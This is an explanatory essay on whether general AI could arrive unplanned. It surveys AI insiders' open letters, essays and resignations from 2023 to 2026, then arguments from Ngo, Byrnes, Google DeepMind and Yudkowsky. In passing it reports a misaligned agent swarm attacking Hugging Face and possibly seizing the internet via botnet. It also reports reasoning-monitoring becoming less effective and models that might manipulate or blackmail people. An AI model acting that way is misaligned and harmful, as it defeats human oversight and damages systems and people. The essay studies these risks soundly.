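In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter said that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control what they were making, and called for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box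 models with emergent capabilities". This passage is closer to the fear of unplanned AGI than anything in the later letters. No major laboratory paused, and Musk incorporated his own AI company the same month the letter was published.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. In his view, the models of the time were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a sustained way, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

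He did sign the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published in May 2023, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't specify what might cause extinction, so a signatory could have been thinking of misuse, rapid progress in AI or unexpected capabilities.

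Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who also signed, had been more specific a few weeks earlier. He left Google that month so he could speak freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. The pace of progress had surprised him even after a career in the field, but he was not describing the sudden appearance of a finished AGI.

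In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about a "right to warn", six of them anonymously. They listed the loss of control of autonomous systems among the risks, along with misinformation and deeper inequality, but their demands concerned secrecy. According to The Hill, they asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid staff to criticise them over risks. The letter suggests that some insiders were keeping quiet for legal reasons, so it is more useful for interpreting what other insiders say than as testimony about AGI.

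In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the call, most of whom did not work for AI companies.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many more company employees spoke publicly in 2026. On 28 July, 1,134 of them published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatories by early August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind.

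*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, reprints in full an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, and that there was a real risk of systems developing "beyond our ability to understand or control". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

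They turned to the government because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. All would be safer if every company slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses its customers and makes nobody safer. Each therefore keeps going, even if all would prefer to stop together.

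Mowshowitz collects comments from the signatories, who hold very different beliefs. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao described a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, worried about misuse and misalignment because new models that raise the stakes of both were arriving every couple of weeks. A Google DeepMind researcher who signs as Xerxes pointed out that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

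Ball and Gao could sign the same letter because its drafters left much of it open to interpretation. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, says they deliberately made the phrase "address emerging risks" as ambiguous as possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, complained that readers would take the phrase to mean today's security failures, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. The number of signatures is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence of how many expect to lose control.

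The signatories were also a small minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz cites a count from the evening of publication that put them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees on LinkedIn, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The proportion among researchers was probably higher, because the LinkedIn figures include people in sales and accounts and names were still coming in. A missing name doesn't necessarily mean disagreement, since some employees may not have seen the letter or may have preferred not to upset a manager. The second reason can't have mattered much at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed the letter.

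### Pachocki and Amodei call for a slower pace

Six weeks later, two of the most senior signatories went further and argued for slowing down now. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results from a research project convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he now expects progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors.

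Pachocki worried mainly that safety techniques were not ready for this. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out as they work. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his admission that this method is becoming less effective. He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail humans*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a set of safety standards. He also feared that a handful of people with powerful computers could do work that once took thousands of experts, and so gain extreme power.

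In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism by people as a separate risk.

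He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and also promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within three days.

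On 30 November Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, and he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called fully automated self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and said AI could not yet do it.

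Amodei also described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

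In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) treats Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods as almost no delay. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach the dangerous level, as he supposes, the waiting periods would add 84 days in total.

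### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, between the two September essays. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his charge that they are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026). Coxon feared the companies' speed and objected to how they were pursuing a goal they have announced.

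At least one person who stayed at Anthropic shared some of his concern. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems.

Earlier resignations are weaker evidence about loss of control than their fame suggests. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was complaining about priorities, and he responded by going to work for Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma warned that the world was in peril when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reports that he blamed a whole series of connected crises, including bioterrorism, though many people took his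 warning to be about AI.

### How much of the testimony concerns surprise

The table sorts the main letters and essays by fear. Surprise is nobody's main subject.

| Text | AGI arrives by surprise | AI advances too fast for safety work | People misuse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | In part: unpredictable models with emergent abilities | Main concern | In part: propaganda |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No cause given | No cause given | No cause given |
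| "Right to warn", June 2024 | No | Loss of control, but not speed | In part: manipulation and misinformation |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | In part: size of the speed-up hard to predict | Main concern | Not named |
| *An Alien Mind*, September 2026 | In part: abilities harder to measure | Main concern | In part: concentration of power |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | In part: sudden acceleration since the summer | Main concern | Named as a separate risk |
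| *Part 2*, November 2026 | In part: time to study each new model | Main concern | Named as a separate risk |

Pachocki comes closest to describing this scenario. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that as AI overtakes people in more and more respects, "it is becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is". He adds that AI need only match enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very dangerous. Together, these remarks describe how a company could pass a dangerous threshold without noticing. Wallstreetcn's *RSI真的来了*, a Chinese report on the essay, also says that he calls large training runs unfathomable experiments whose results often stun the laboratory. The report's style is breathless, so its wording may be stronger than his.

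Elsewhere in the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research but has chosen not to prioritize this because it considers self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent. Such choices give the company some influence over which abilities arrive first. But it is also choosing to speed up AI research, which makes it harder to predict when other abilities will arrive.

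Anthropic's 14-day wait is a modest precaution, intended partly to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Developers would not need that time if they knew what they had made as soon as they finished training it. Fourteen days may not be long enough to find a hidden ability.

### Insiders who disagree

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the premise of these warnings. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as a threat to humanity's existence was "complete B.S.", and he has long argued that language models lack abilities that even a cat has, such as an understanding of the physical world. Like most respondents to the AAAI survey, he doubts that scaling up these models will produce AGI.

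Other critics accept that powerful AI is coming but object to the remedy. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said Amodei's November essay contained pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. In China, *我们不能被硅谷"AI刹车论"吓住* (2026), a commentary on the news site Huxiu, disputes Pachocki's claim that AI is "grown more than designed". It argues that people choose the data, the objective and the training method, and can switch the training off, so being unable to explain a system does not mean being unable to control it. That inference is sound, but it does not answer Pachocki's point that these choices don't tell developers which abilities will emerge.

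### What insiders stand to gain

Executives who warn about their own products attract suspicion, because saying a technology is powerful enough to end the world also suggests that it is worth buying. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essays, and The New Indian Express put the company's expected value above two trillion dollars. Quartz observed that an earlier essay, from January 2026, also reads as a positioning statement.

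A second suspicion is that the leading companies want rules their challengers cannot afford. Trump asked whether any industry had ever lobbied for rules that would ruin it. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, openly available models.

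The suspicion fits some of the proposals better than others. Embedded evaluators would mainly burden companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, though they might discourage a smaller firm from trying to reach it. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop competitors from training cheap models on the output of expensive ones. Those measures would directly weaken Anthropic's rivals, whether or not they made anyone safer.

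Amodei acknowledges the accusations of hype and regulatory capture and replies that Anthropic has spoken about risk in spite of them. He can also point to his work on AI safety in 2016, before Anthropic existed. His best evidence is the delay to the next model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics such as Häggström think the sacrifice is far too small for the danger Amodei describes, but a company interested only in publicity would not have needed to make it. Praise from competitors is weaker evidence because it requires no sacrifice. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay, and Google then released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

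Coxon is harder to accuse of salesmanship. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". People rarely give up that much money for a belief they do not hold. His post drew more than 115 million views, but he could hardly have counted on that, since Sharma's had drawn about a million in two days. He could still be wrong, because sincere people can misjudge a technology, and those who resign over a danger are the ones most convinced of it.

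Self-interest also can't explain why people without shares in AI companies say much the same. The academics in the AI Impacts survey, for example, did not consider the risk negligible. Dissenters can have interests too. Le Pogam, for instance, runs a start-up that new rules might one day cover.

Insiders' knowledge of unreleased systems is valuable but hard for outsiders to check. Pachocki, for example, bases his expectation of self-improvement on internal results that people outside OpenAI can't verify. Some of the predictions can at least be tested soon. Coxon warned that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Amodei's deadline for a swarm that could seize the internet falls between March and September of that year, but he would not be proved wrong if no swarm did so, because he said only that it could have the ability.

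## Arguments about whether general intelligence could arise unplanned

Outsiders cannot check what Pachocki has seen inside OpenAI, but they can assess the four ways that writers on AI safety say general intelligence could arrive unplanned. Training aimed at something else could produce it as a by-product. A small team could find a method that works far better than its members expected. Many limited AI agents could together form a general system that nobody designed. And because people disagree about what would show that AGI is near, even a company that is looking for it could be unprepared when it arrives.

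### General skill as a by-product of training

Training strengthens whatever lowers a model's error or raises its reward, whether or not anyone intended the resulting skill. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of tests. For short programs, a good knowledge of programming is enough. A long program is more likely to work if the model plans by dividing the job into parts, tackling them in a sensible order and foreseeing what could go wrong. When a program crashes, it helps to guess the cause and devise a check that would expose a wrong guess, much as scientists do. The company wanted only software, but training may also have strengthened the model's planning and research skills because they helped it earn reward.

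*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that a model can develop situational awareness without its developers asking for it. Situational awareness means that the model uses knowledge about itself and its circumstances when it chooses what to do. A model that can tell what it knows from what it doesn't will express the right amount of confidence, and one that knows its own abilities will choose plans it can carry out. Both raise the reward on many training tasks. When the researchers asked a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 difficult questions about topics such as its architecture and training, it got 85 per cent right without any worked examples. This is only weak evidence that the ability arose unplanned, because OpenAI may have taught the model some of the answers.

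Ngo and colleagues also warn that properties nobody has seen before could surface "with little lead time", but they do not argue that AGI will be an accident. They assume that developers train one large model on a wide range of computer tasks, as a company trying to build AGI would. Applying their mechanism to unplanned AGI requires the further assumption that a network can learn one general skill more easily than a separate trick for each task. That is plausible when the tasks are many and varied, just as it is easier to learn long multiplication than to memorise the product of every pair of numbers. It is less plausible for skills that the training tasks hardly use.

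*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep The Future Human, compares AI development with aviation. Engineers have to understand flight better to build a better aeroplane, but developers can make a more powerful model without understanding it any better than its predecessor. The comparison suggests why by-products might surprise developers. The same text describes companies racing one another to AGI, so it doesn't support the idea that they might build it without wanting to.

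The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that general intelligence could emerge as a by-product of training. He wrote the essay in October, after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-produced mathematical manuscripts. He accepts that training can produce unexpected abilities, but only "within a prescribed space of possibilities", because people supply the objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and the model gets better at it. He argues that the great advances in science changed the framework scientists worked in, and asks what measure of error anyone could have reduced to discover calculus or evolution. He adds that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking behind them.

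Klainerman also makes a comparison with biology. Chemists have made many of the components of living cells, but after seventy years they still cannot assemble a working cell from them, partly because reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are present. He uses the comparison to argue against self-improving AI, but it would also apply to the idea that a collection of impressive skills must eventually amount to general intelligence.

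His objection is strong against predictions that AI will soon revolutionise science by itself, but weaker against the claim that AGI, as most people define it, could arrive unplanned. A system could match people across most intellectual tasks without inventing a theory, since hardly any people have invented one. A company could also lose control of a model that could not have discovered calculus. The objection is stronger under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns something new.

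LeCun's case is narrower, because he accepts that machines could become generally intelligent but denies that language models will lead to this. He argues that text carries only a small part of what a child or an animal learns from seeing and handling things, and that a system which produces text one fragment at a time has no good way to predict the results of an action before taking it. He would rather build systems that learn to predict the physical world. If he is right, training ever larger language models will improve them but will not produce AGI.

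Defenders of the by-product argument can answer that developers no longer rely on text alone. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count search, tools and agent software as part of the current way of building AI in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The coding model in the example learns from whether its programs run, which goes beyond imitating what people have written. So even if LeCun is right about what text prediction lacks, developers could supply some of it without realising how much difference it would make.

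Another reason for doubt is that large training runs are expensive and closely watched. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. A run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 did, and getting there would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A company would spend that much only deliberately, and would probably be hoping for more than a coding assistant. This makes it hard to believe that AGI could arrive at the frontier by pure accident, with nobody aiming for it.

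Cost is less of a safeguard against AGI that arrives early or goes unrecognised. During a training run, engineers can most easily track the model's error, which falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve as computing power grows. The curve does not show which abilities the model gains as its error falls.

### A method that works better than expected

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with LeCun that language models will not become AGI, which is a large part of why he is worried. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he expects somebody to discover a different kind of learning method, built on what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks the new method could go from useless to superhuman before most people had heard of it. "Foom" is slang for this kind of sudden rise to superhuman ability.

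Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. The instructions for building one fit into the genome, which is rather small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same unmodified brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which anyone needed on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that a fairly compact learning method can produce general intelligence. Researchers have been trying for decades to find out how it works.

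Byrnes guesses that training a system of this kind to human level might take a single gaming graphics card instead of a data centre. He also guesses that once the method looked relevant to AGI at all, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which 15 people could do in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take at most two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would take the method from first looking relevant to AGI to superintelligence, perhaps within the same week.

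He argues that the gap would be so short because the new system would not learn mainly by imitation. Language models became useful early by imitating what people had written. A system that worked like a brain would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled person, but very little more to take it far beyond that. The makers of a brain-like system might therefore see nothing impressive until they had almost finished. In a 1959 passage that Shah and colleagues quote, I. J. Good similarly suspected that machine brains would probably not be really useful until they were close to the critical size, so the transition would be very short.

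The researchers in this scenario are trying to build AGI, or at least something better than a language model, so only the timing would be accidental. It would also happen where few people were looking. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system, so governments would gain only a little from knowing where the large data centres are. A company could take every precaution with its own models and still be surprised by an AGI that another group built.

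An obvious reply is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he cites exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. The suitcase is a weak parallel because luggage never had a large research field. A better example he gives is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that many of the best mathematicians have failed to settle despite a million-dollar prize. Effort and money do not guarantee a quick discovery, nor are they evidence that there is something simple to discover.

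A commenter on the essay at the Alignment Forum, where it appeared as *Foom and Doom 1*, doubted that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. The core of today's language models would fit into a 30-page guide, but getting from the idea to the present models still took many years. The commenter also thought it might be possible to combine the new method with language models, which would make AI's rise more gradual.

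Byrnes's general answer to claims that progress would be gradual is that something would have to slow the system down after it had become impressive but before it became superhuman, and he cannot see what would. This is the weakest part of his case, because engineers discover many obstacles only when they try to build something, and nobody has tried to build this system. He does not defend his estimate of the computing power in the essay, and says that it rests largely on opinions about what the brain computes. He also reckons that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety disagree with him and expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

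*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, makes the smaller, more defensible claim that AGI could come soon even if LeCun is right that it requires a new method. The post applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Under this rule, if people have waited t years for the next big discovery, the probability that they will wait at least another s years is t ÷ (t + s). The design behind language models dates from 2017, nine years before the post, so the chance of a comparable discovery within the next three years is 1 − 9 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years.

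The arithmetic is sound, but the rule is a poor fit for so few events. The gaps between the discoveries that Astral Codex Ten lists range from two years to 43. Discovering a new method is also not the same as creating AGI. The post is more convincing on what would happen after such a discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the 2017 design, and the post attributes most of that delay to scaling up. The leading companies already have the computing power, so they could apply a promising new method at full size almost at once. That would leave their safety staff less time to learn how it behaved.

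### Whether weaker systems would come first

The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that before anyone built a machine capable of taking control, people would have built clumsier ones and then one that was nearly capable of it, so they would have warning and time to react. Most technology has developed gradually in this way.

Google DeepMind bases much of its safety plan on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. Under this assumption, general ability improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. That would let developers test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. Shah and colleagues write that if a single step led from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

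Their assumption leaves room for surprises within three limits:

- Jumps must not be too large. A model that could never do a certain task may begin to manage it sometimes, but should not go straight to doing it reliably.
- They must not happen too often, because emergency work on each one is expensive.
- They must not be too general. If a model suddenly becomes brilliant at finding flaws in software but still loses track of any plan after an hour, the second weakness limits the damage it can do with the first.

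An unplanned AGI that arrived as a sudden leap in all abilities would break the last of these limits, so the assumption comes close to denying that current methods could produce one. Shah and colleagues support the assumption with studies in which average performance across many tests rose predictably with computing power. But averages can hide jumps in single abilities, which researchers have tried to measure during training.

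Even if the assumption holds, developers may not get much warning, because it relates ability to resources without limiting how fast those resources grow. Suppose that resources now grow fourfold a year and that automated research made them grow fourfold a month. A company that tested its models every three months would then find that resources had grown 64-fold between tests. Ability would still rise smoothly with resources, but the change since the last test would astonish the staff.

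The assumption also depends on developers keeping to the current way of building AI. Shah and colleagues think they will, because no alternative has comparable results, expertise or investment behind it. They accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new method took over. Their reasoning applies least well to the researchers Byrnes imagines, who work with toy models and need very little money. The two sides disagree more about whether a radically new method exists, and how soon anyone will find it, than about what it would do.

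A weaker system serves as a warning only if somebody notices what it can do. Shah and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, partly because a company's users will probably discover abilities that its own testers missed. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to appear before any such system has gone on sale. When Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models in 2026 to limit misuse, it also lost some of the users most likely to find what it had overlooked.

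### Many limited agents

The arguments so far concern a single model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, suggests that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from them, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first then combines the results into a report that none of them could have written alone.

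People already divide work among specialists. No single employee of a car maker could build a car, but the company makes thousands. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to specialise too, because the best model is too expensive for most jobs. They think businesses will buy cheaper specialist agents and use software to send each task to the right one. Common protocols make these agents easier to connect by letting agents from different companies exchange data and requests.

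Each company in such a network would have designed its own agent, but nobody would have designed the network as a whole. General ability could build up slowly as more agents joined, or arrive suddenly if somebody introduced a much better program for dividing up the work. Tomašev and colleagues think the speed will depend partly on how easy it is to deploy agents. The network will stay sparse if deployment remains difficult and expensive, but it could grow faster than the safety measures around it if deployment becomes almost effortless.

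The most believable way for AGI to arise without anyone trying to build it is through many firms each seeking help with ordinary tasks, such as handling invoices or customer complaints.

A general intelligence formed from a patchwork of limited agents would also be easy to miss, because developers mostly test models one at a time and each would appear limited. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network for tasks that no member can do alone, and for tightly connected groups of agents that persist over time. This is difficult to do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs rules for economies of AI agents, takes the patchwork idea seriously but concedes that its own design could not detect such an intelligence, because it monitors single agents and unusual dealings between pairs but does not analyse the network as a whole.

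One difficulty with the idea is that errors accumulate. If each of 20 agents in a row does its part correctly 90 per cent of the time, and nobody checks the work, the result will be right only about 12 per cent of the time. Agents can check one another, but those built on the same model are likely to miss the same errors, so adding more of them helps little.

It is also hard to decide which groups count as generally intelligent, because any collection of software that includes a capable person can do whatever that person can. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that what matters is who sets the aims. They would count a network that chose its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, though in a weaker sense. They also say they are describing large future networks, not today's. Their argument therefore gives a reason to watch for such networks but doesn't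 show that they are coming.

### No agreed sign that AGI is near

A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued more broadly that no event will convince everyone that AGI of any kind is close. His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

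The students could all see the smoke, but Yudkowsky believes they stayed because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He expects every sign of approaching AGI to be like the smoke, with some people alarmed, others calm and most checking how those around them react.

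Eliezer Yudkowsky uses historical examples to show that even inventors misjudge how close they are to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that people judge how far away a solution is by how hard the problem feels, and it keeps feeling hard until somebody has nearly solved it.

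Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured an answer. An expert who knows that AGI is decades away ought to find this question easy.

An unsigned explainer, *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including victory at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has since managed them all without general agreement that AGI was close, much as Yudkowsky expected. People sometimes have good reason to discount a milestone. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Yudkowsky writes, people mostly learned that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. They could draw a similar conclusion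 about almost any milestone.

The examples of Wright and Fermi are less conclusive than they look, because it is easy to find forecasts that erred in the other direction. Shah and colleagues mention Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They also cite a study of 95 predictions about AI, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts. History shows that such forecasts are unreliable, but not that they usually predict too late a date.

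By the end, Fermi was also no longer surprised. Yudkowsky himself says that three months before the reactor ran, Fermi could see how to make it work, while almost everyone outside the project still thought it was decades away. The example is therefore good evidence that AGI could arrive years before most people expect it, but poor evidence that its developers would fail to recognise it. The second claim also depends on the fact that AI developers find out what they have made by testing it, whereas Fermi could calculate what his reactor would do.

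If signs are always open to dispute, planners can agree in advance on what they will mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the direction of RAND's researchers, suggests setting triggers for planners to reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. The report also observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Agreed triggers would not end those disagreements, since people can dispute measurements too, but they would make it harder to change the thresholds afterwards.

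The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", deny that AGI is a threshold. They argue that a technology changes the world through the slow work of adapting it to each use, so nothing in particular happens on the day a model first meets someone's definition of AGI. If they are right, there is no threshold for developers to cross by accident. The confusion over whether Astra was AGI fits this view, since it made no obvious difference to what Astra could do.

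Byrnes replies that truly general systems would not need the slow work of being adapted to each new use. A person who wants to control a new kind of robot remotely practises for a few hours and gets better, without starting a research project. A general AI would adapt itself in the same way. The dispute is therefore about whether adapting AI to new uses will remain a human job, which people can observe industry by industry.

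Rejecting the idea of a threshold also does not rule out a nasty surprise. A hospital may need ten years to change how it works before AI makes much difference to its patients. But an agent that has become good at breaking into computers can be useful without anyone's permission, and it is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it general.

### What each camp would call accidental

Suppose the company with the coding model releases it, and six months later the staff realise that it can also plan a product launch, talk customers out of cancelling and carry out a research project, none of which anyone had tested for.

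Ngo and colleagues offer an explanation for the abilities themselves. Planning and research helped the model write working software, so training rewarded them. Persuasion is less obviously useful for programming, but the model was also pre-trained on many arguments, and human raters may have preferred answers that sounded convincing. On this account, the company trained the model to have these abilities without fully realizing it.

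Brooks, and Shah and colleagues, would ask what the previous version of the system could do. If it could already make mediocre plans and occasionally win over a customer, there was no leap, and the only accident was that nobody had checked for these abilities. If it could do none of these things, three separate abilities appeared at once, which is the kind of broad jump that Google DeepMind's plan assumes will not happen.

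Yudkowsky would be most interested in the six months. He would think some of the staff had probably seen the model do something odd in that time. They would have had good reasons to think it was a fluke, and each could see that nobody else was raising concerns. He would also expect the staff to keep arguing about what it meant after they had all seen it.

Tomašev and colleagues would look beyond the company that develops a model to the systems its customers build with it. A model that plans well but has no money, memory or access to other systems is limited in what it can do. If a customer connects it to agents that have all three, the combined system may be generally intelligent even though the model alone isn't, and neither the company nor the customer will have decided to build a general intelligence.

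Sceptics would first dispute that the model is generally intelligent, before disputing how it came about. LeCun and Klainerman might say that it is recombining plans and arguments that people once wrote down, and that it would fail at a problem unlike anything in its training. Byrnes shares much of this doubt. He would ask whether the model could found and run a large business with no human help, and if it couldn't, he would go back to worrying about small experimental models built by others. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that an ability to do research changes little until someone makes a deliberate decision to give the model a laboratory to run.

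The company could settle some of this in an afternoon by testing the previous version for the same three abilities, if it kept a copy. Testing whether the new version can handle problems unlike those in its training would take longer, because someone would have to write the problems first.

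## Arguments about whether control would then be lost

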